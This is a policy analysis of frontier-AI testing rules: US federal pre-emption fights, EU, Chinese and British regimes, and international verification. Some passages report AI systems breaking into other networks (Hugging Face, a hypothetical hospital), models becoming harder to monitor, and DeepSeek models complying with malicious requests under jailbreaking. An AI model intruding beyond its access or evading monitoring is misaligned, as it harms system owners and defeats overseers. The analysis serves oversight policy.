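Republican opposition to pre-emption was weaker than that vote makes it look, because at least some Republicans objected to that particular deal and not to pre-emption itself. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, helped negotiate the five-year version, then turned against it and led the effort to remove it. In March 2026, she released her own draft, which would override at least some state AI laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt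 states*.

President Trump next tried to curb state AI laws with an executive order, which he signed in December 2025. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list those it considered burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. But a president can't cancel a state law by order, and states kept enacting them. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed S.B. 315 the following July. Pritzker said Congress and the president should be passing similar laws but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported.

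State legislators had also made their bills harder to attack. After the veto of S.B. 1047, they focused on transparency and dropped more controversial provisions, such as liability for developers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 was the first serious attempt to trade limits on state AI laws for federal rules on frontier developers. Representative Jay Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, accepted the federal rules, and Representative Lori Trahan, who had long wanted more oversight of AI, accepted the limits on states. The draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year and made it a regulator. Large developers would have had to publish frameworks, report incidents and hire auditors licensed by CAISI. In return, for three years, states could not have made or enforced any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

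The draft text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) defines development to include evaluating a model before release and deciding whether it meets safety or capability thresholds. A state law requiring pre-release tests would therefore have been among those most clearly overridden. State attorneys general could still have received the federal audit reports and sued developers that broke the audit rules.

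The limit on the states would have taken effect on the day the draft became law, while the first audits, the other half of the bargain, could have come a year later. Both provisions would have expired on the same day unless Congress renewed them. With an audit every six months, a developer would have gone through about four by then.

### Who objected to the draft

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft. Safety groups were the most vocal. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that overriding state laws would be a "generational mistake", because states had protected families from technology companies while Congress stalled. His group ran advertisements against the idea in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts. Brendan Steinhauser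 of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but thought a national standard should protect people at least as much as the state laws it replaced. House Democrats' own AI commission said the draft didn't "meet the enormity of the moment".

Companies had reasons to hesitate too. The Illinois legislature had just passed a bill requiring a yearly audit by a firm the developer chose, while the federal draft would have required two audits a year by a licensed firm. Companies would mainly have gained protection from laws that states hadn't passed yet, and that protection would have expired after three years, about as long as it takes to design and train a couple of generations of models.

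Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, made the most careful case for repairing the draft instead of rejecting it. He called it the best federal framework anyone had introduced, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. He expects that only the federal government could manage serious national security risks from AI and that it needs years to build the expertise, which is a good argument for starting early, even with a weak law.

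Bullock's main objection was the reach of the pre-emption clause. Trahan's office said the clause would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, along with a California law on training data and part of another on watermarks. Bullock thought it would go much further, because courts tend to look at what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court blocked a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because the ban in effect dictated how slaughterhouses operated. By the same reasoning, a state law about chatbots for children might be pre-empted if companies could comply only by training their models differently. Bullock also expected the draft to override a Texas law that forbids developing AI systems in order to produce child sexual abuse material, an outcome few legislators would want to defend to voters.

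He proposed that Congress override state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, and replace each with a federal rule. He also wanted a clear penalty for developers that ignore an auditor's recommendations, and protection for employees who report serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law.

### The July compromise and its collapse

Obernolte and Trahan took much of this advice. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, limits pre-emption to the three subjects Bullock had named. States would keep their laws on children's safety, their general consumer and criminal laws, and their rules for government purchases. In a collection of reactions from Trahan's office, Bullock called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

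On testing, though, the July text was in one way stricter on the states than the June draft. Its pre-emption section has no expiry date, and it covers any state requirement that a developer get approval before releasing a model or give outsiders access to evaluate it for catastrophic risks. States would have permanently lost the power to require capability tests, and the bill didn't require government testing either. The section's effect on existing laws is also unclear, because it bars only "new substantive obligations". The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute asked Congress to leave state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready.

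By September, the safety coalition had hardened its position. Its letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI, asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed. In December, the three main frontier bills took roughly that position. Hashim and colleagues point out that none of them (SAFE, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act) overrides stronger state laws, and call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

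The elections probably explain part of the change. Democrats will soon control both houses, so Democratic sponsors have less reason to give up state laws in exchange for Republican support. Any who did would face opposition from the groups that advertised against Trahan. The summer's incidents also made it harder to argue that states should stop legislating and wait for Congress.

Dropping pre-emption loses Republican support. Obernolte does not sponsor the version without it, and only one Republican backs any of the three bills, although Democrats will need some Republican votes in the Senate. Companies also lose the single set of rules that would have been their best reason to accept a federal duty.

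A narrower deal might win back some Republicans and companies. Congress could override only state laws that require capability tests, starting on the day federal testing begins. If the federal agency ran out of staff or stopped testing, states could again require their own tests. Because no state requires such tests yet, the override would not repeal any existing law, and companies would never face separate state reviews. Safety groups could accept it more easily than the July text, which would also have replaced state rules on transparency and incidents.

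### Whether state laws help or hinder a federal duty

State laws have shaped the federal bills. The June draft copied some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from S.B. 53, and the sponsors of the July bill promised to prevent what the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte called a "patchwork" of state rules. Obernolte might not have agreed to federal audits if there had been no state laws to override.

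DLA Piper (2026) finds the three state laws very similar, apart from the audits Illinois requires. A company that reports every incident within 24 hours and hires a yearly auditor would meet most of the requirements that differ between them. That cost is small for a laboratory with $6 billion in revenue, so the company has little reason to accept a 30-day federal test in exchange for relief from the state laws. The laws may also let members of Congress tell worried voters that states are already regulating AI.

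On balance, the state laws have probably made a federal law on transparency and audits more likely, but they have done little for mandatory capability testing. They impose no testing duty that companies would want Congress to replace, and the federal bills have lost sponsors over pre-emption. That could change if California or New York passed a pre-release testing law. Companies might then prefer a single federal test to the prospect of several state reviews by people without access to classified information.

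## Agreeing on tests across borders

American developers sell their models almost everywhere, so a US testing law would add to the rules other governments already have. The European Union requires developers to test their most capable models and can also test them itself. China requires companies to complete a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public, though the assessment covers different dangers. Britain has well-funded government testers but no law requiring developers to cooperate with them.

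### The EU's duty to evaluate

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, normally those above its compute threshold, to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing. They must also reduce the serious risks they find, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Developers that sign the July 2025 code of practice, which details these duties, must assess the risks of weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and should generally involve an outside evaluator. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. The Act itself doesn't require an outside evaluator, and CSIS notes that the idea is controversial in Europe too.

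Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents. If these leave doubts about compliance, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also ask the developer to fix, restrict or withdraw the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a laboratory that earns $6 billion a year, 3% is $180 million, or 1,800 times the fine that a House committee proposed for withholding information under the Defense Production Act.

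Developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model. Under the code, they report on their own evaluation around the time of launch, and the Commission can act on what it reads. If a developer's own tests showed its model breaking into a hospital network, the developer would have to reduce that risk to a level it could defend as acceptable. The Commission might learn of the problem only from the developer's report.

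Enforcement has started slowly. The evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Under the assumptions used earlier for CAISI, that team could fully test about 13 of the 24 models that developers release each year. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

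By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes these questions and an open letter urging EU leaders to go further, if necessary with evaluations, fines and the removal of models from the market. The letter's signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

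According to Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI did report the incident to the AI Office, but perhaps only after the post was published.

The EU shows that a group of democracies can adopt a testing duty with large penalties, even though France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct for general-purpose models instead of binding rules in late 2023. The duty passed as part of a much broader AI law, and companies helped write the code that contains the details. The duty has lasted so far. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028, but its powers over general-purpose models began on time.

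### What China checks before release

China has had a form of pre-release assessment since August 2023. A company that wants to offer the mainland public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, companies treat this filing as a condition of launch.

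A national standard describes the assessment in unusual detail. The developer has to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, test the service on at least 1,000 of them, and show that it answers at least 90% of those acceptably. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions, and it may refuse no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. The risks covered include subversion, promotion of terrorism, discrimination, and violations of privacy and trade secrets.

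These tests mainly measure how the public version of a model behaves, so a chatbot that refused every question about nerve agents could do well even if the underlying model could explain how to make them. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the government's standards committee updated in September 2025, warns that models could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it isn't binding. The 2023 rules also exempt organisations that develop models without offering a service to the mainland public, so a laboratory that only published weights for download could arguably claim the exemption.

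Chinese companies have registered several hundred services while staying close to the technical frontier, which is decent evidence that requiring an assessment before launch doesn't have to cripple an industry. It is much weaker evidence that a democracy could adopt such a requirement, because the Chinese regulator didn't have to win over an opposition party or defend its rules before an independent court.

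### Britain's missing bill

Britain's AI Security Institute relies on developers' permission to test their models. The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, but the promised bill had not become law by December 2026. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling in October to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew.

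One of those calls came from Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Its report *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identified ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of legal powers to access models and stop releases, and weak safeguards for irreversible releases. Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to the governing party.

On 6 December, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a law requiring independent tests. He warned that Britain could lose access to models developed overseas if it acted alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He pointed out that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China.

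Reynolds's worry is reasonable. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU because it considered the rules there unpredictable, and a company would lose far fewer customers by skipping Britain than by skipping the EU. But having no law doesn't guarantee access either. In June 2026 British users lost Fable for 19 days because of a letter from Washington. If a British testing law accepted the evidence developers already prepare for the EU, they would have little reason to stay away, though British testers would get less information than they would from their own test.

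### The argument about losing to China

Opponents of a US testing requirement argue that it would slow US developers, help Chinese developers catch up and so make the United States less secure. This follows only if the delay is large compared with the American lead and Chinese developers don't face a similar delay. The lead that matters must also be the lead in public releases, and losing part of it must reduce security more than the tests improve it.

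In December 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones. If the gap is six months, a 30-day review would cut the lead to five months and a 90-day review would cut it to three. The delays don't add up from one model to the next, because a developer can train its next model while officials examine the last. After ten 30-day reviews, the public would still get each model only one month late. The delays would add up if reviews tied up the engineers and computers needed for new work, or if lost sales left the company with less money for training. An approval system without a deadline could use up the whole lead.

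Chinese companies already face an assessment at home, though it may not take as long as a full capability test. A company that releases a model later isn't necessarily behind in technology, because the company and the government can keep using the model during its review. Releasing a model early can even help rivals if they train their own models on its answers, as American companies accuse Chinese laboratories of doing.

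Open-weight models make the security question harder. Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights 12 days later. By 3 December it led all open-weight models on an index discussed in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%. A Chinese developer gave up some capability for safety without an American law requiring it, but anyone can now download a model that is far better at hacking than the previous one.

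If a free Chinese model will have the same abilities in six months, banning an American model protects hospitals for six months at most. This weakens the case for a long ban but strengthens the case for testing. By testing the best American model in January, the government can learn what criminals may be able to download in July, and hospitals can use the time to repair their systems. Without the test, defenders might have to learn about the danger from the first attacks.

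The United States can also test Chinese models, at least when their weights are public. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI didn't need China's permission, but it could start testing only after DeepSeek had published the weights, when it was too late to withdraw them.

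The competition argument is therefore fairly strong against a 90-day review and very strong against an open-ended one. It is weak against a 30-day review if the agency has enough staff to finish on time.

### Why governments rarely test together

In late 2024, the American and British government institutes tested two commercial models together before launch, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests, and they compared their findings. The cooperation worked, but under about the easiest conditions, with two close allies, willing companies and mostly unclassified material.

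Classified tests are much harder to share. A 1958 defence agreement lets Britain exchange information about nuclear weapons design with the United States, but most other allies have nothing comparable. German officials, for instance, might have to accept an American finding about nuclear knowledge without seeing the test questions. They would have good reason to hesitate before banning a product on that basis, especially if the finding helped one American company against another.

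Companies worry about foreign testers because, as with separate state tests, every extra tester gives thieves another place to steal a model from, and because a foreign government may want to use the model's hacking skills as well as measure them. Companies also may not be free to give foreign testers access. The June directive barred all foreign nationals from Fable and Mythos, so its wording also covered British government testers, who had helped to examine Fable weeks earlier.

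The main obstacle to agreement between rivals is verification. A model is a file that its owner can copy or hide on ordinary storage, which makes it harder to find than a missile silo. If China told the United States that it had tested its most capable model, American officials couldn't easily check that no better one existed. They also couldn't be sure that the tested model was the one in use. Inspectors could record the tested model's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. But they would need access to the running model to compare fingerprints later, and every routine update would change the code.

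A different approach is to monitor AI chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to align national testing systems and check that countries enforce them. Countries without a certified system would not be allowed to import the most advanced chips. Auditors could receive anonymised reports on the use of large data centres and send randomly chosen chips a mathematical challenge. A chip that answered late might be busy with an undeclared training run.

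Belfield's scheme benefits from a concentrated supply chain. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of countries that export goods with both civilian and nuclear uses, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But Belfield assumes that progress will continue to depend largely on computing power, and concedes that big improvements in algorithms would make the scheme much less attractive. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations, so an inspector looking only for enormous training runs could miss some of the most capable models. Even with a perfect count of chips, inspectors would learn only that somebody had trained a model and would still not know what it could do.

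### What governments have signed

Governments made two public appeals for shared tests in the autumn of 2026, and the head of the United Nations made a third. The earliest, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), appeared on 21 September, signed by leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. By the next day the number of countries had risen to 21, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

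In November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)).

| Appeal | What it asks for on testing | Who backed it | Who stayed out |
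|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | Company protocols with mandatory testing before release; independent evaluators with enough access; perhaps an international institution | 20 countries at first, including Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, and the European Commission president | The United States and China; Britain, France and Japan were not on the first list |
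| Paris Call, 9 November | A common evaluation framework; independent evaluators where appropriate; alerts about serious incidents | Six governments and ten companies at first, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI | The United States, China, Google and Meta |
| UN Secretary-General's call, 23 November | Independent ways to evaluate powerful models; openness about incidents and near misses | The Secretary-General; it was not a document for states to sign | Not applicable |

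The September call asks companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing". This is weaker than the demand for mandatory testing that news reports described, because a company can make a test mandatory for its own staff without any law that punishes the company for skipping it. Still, 20 governments signed a text that uses the word "mandatory", and legislators in those countries can quote it.

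The Paris Call, which companies also signed, does not use the word "mandatory" (full text in Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). In one passage, the signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards, under official oversight and with independent evaluation. In another, developers promise to support independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which a company could cite to keep testers away. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power, and that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, but the United States didn't sign.

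Governments have published different lists of signatories to the Paris call for AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, and welcomes other endorsements. The Dutch list, dated a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one company, Sakana AI. The texts also differ slightly. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the most urgent priorities, but the Canadian version does not.

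The day after his Barbados speech, Guterres asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). He had suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). A year is very little time to reach such an agreement, and Washington has been hostile to the idea. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

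US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither meeting led to shared tests. The EU hopes that the US midterm results will make a global agreement easier, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opening to work with Congress but expected it to take time. Congress can pass a testing law but can't negotiate with China for the president.

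A network of national testing bodies does the most practical work. It began in 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the EU, but not China. Its members later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They have run the same tests on publicly available models and compared the results, partly to see how much small differences in method matter. The Paris Call recognises the network's role in making results comparable between countries. The call's signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. CAISI would currently struggle to do the same because it has stopped publishing its research.

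### Inspecting chemical plants and laboratories

Governments have tried before to send inspectors into private industry to look for dangerous technology, with very different results for chemistry and biology.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors visit chemical plants. American chemical companies helped design the inspections, hosted trial visits and urged the Senate to approve the treaty, which it did by 74 votes to 26. The companies wanted to protect the industry's reputation and avoid losing export sales, since the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that don't join.

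The inspection rules also protected companies' secrets. Under "managed access", plant staff can cover equipment or switch off screens unrelated to the inspection. Congress also barred inspectors from sending samples to foreign laboratories and let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Critics thought the president's power to refuse weakened the treaty, because other countries could adopt the same exception.

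The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. In 2001, after six years of talks, negotiators had a draft protocol that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and accept visits to them. The United States rejected it that July. Its chief negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk without doing much to catch cheats. Drug companies feared that visitors would learn about valuable microbes and production methods, and the government had biodefence research to protect. The United States kept its position even after letters containing anthrax killed five Americans a few months later.

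AI testing seems closer to the biological case because in both, a small, easily copied object can be a valuable product and part of a weapon, and governments have secret programmes of their own. The history also suggests that a shocking attack may not lead to inspections if officials believe they won't work, so a disaster may not produce an AI treaty.

AI capability testing differs from inspection under weapons treaties in at least two ways. Chemical inspectors can compare what a factory bought with what it made and measure what is left in the tanks. Nobody can do such accounting for a model, since its owner can make a perfect copy without using up any material. The treaties also forbid weapons, so inspectors look for signs of a forbidden purpose, while AI evaluators assess what somebody else might do with a lawful product.

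In some ways software is easier to inspect. Testers in several countries can run identical copies of an open-weight model and repeat experiments as often as they like, whereas a biological sample can die or change on the way to the laboratory. They can also test a closed model over a secure connection while its parameters stay on the company's servers, which is a better form of managed access than any chemical plant can offer.

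The biggest difference between AI and chemical weapons may be how quickly AI changes. Diplomats spent more than a decade negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the chemicals hardly changed in that time. A treaty that named particular AI tests or a compute threshold would probably be out of date before enough countries had ratified it.

Chemical companies supported inspections because the rules protected their secrets and they would have lost customers by staying out. The EU can already create a similar incentive for AI developers, since one that refuses its tests could lose a market of about 450 million people. The American government has no such incentive to join, because its developers would bear most of the burden.

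### Steps short of a treaty

States could start by agreeing on methods, such as how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use and how to report uncertainty, without showing each other classified questions. An open-weight model like Kimi K3.1 Pro is ideal for practice. If British testers get it to complete 70% of a set of hacking tasks and French testers get 50%, the difference probably comes from how well each team drew out its abilities, because both used the same model. Chinese testers could try the same tasks without any country revealing secrets.

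Britain could promote this when it holds the G20 presidency in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use the presidency to advance work on international AI standards, according to *PM call with President Macron of France* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). That is easier to promise than a domestic testing law, though Britain would be asking other countries to adopt standards that its own developers have no legal duty to meet.

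The next step would be mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's tests. This would avoid the delays of repeating tests in each country, which separate state tests would also cause. For example, the United States, Britain or the EU could run the unclassified cyber tests and send the full results to the other two. Each government would still decide for itself whether the risk was acceptable, since a country with poorly defended hospitals may reasonably be more cautious. Governments would mostly still run their own weapons tests when those tests rely on secrets.

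The experience of drug regulators is encouraging, but their progress was slow. The EU and the United States first agreed in 1998 to work towards accepting each other's inspections of medicine factories. The arrangement did not cover human medicines across the whole EU until 2019, after American officials had assessed the inspectors of every member state. AI testers would have to build the same trust, so it makes sense to begin with two or three institutes that already know each other's work.

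Sharing incident alerts is probably the easiest of these steps, because nobody has to open an unreleased model to a foreign government. The nuclear industry has a precedent for this too. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September countries had adopted a convention requiring early warning of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. The Soviet Union and the United States both signed it during the Cold War.

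An AI alert could describe the kind of model involved, what it did, which systems were exposed and what defenders should fix, without explaining how to repeat the attack. It could also cover test results. If American testers found on day 20 of a review that a model could break into a hospital network, they could warn foreign cyber agencies about the flaws before the model went on sale. Companies would want officials to promise not to reveal the release date, and the NSA might object to sharing flaws it hoped to use.

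An alert system can pass on only what governments know. The EU can fine a developer that hides a serious incident. In the United States, developers must report serious incidents to California's emergency services office, but no federal law requires them to tell the federal government.
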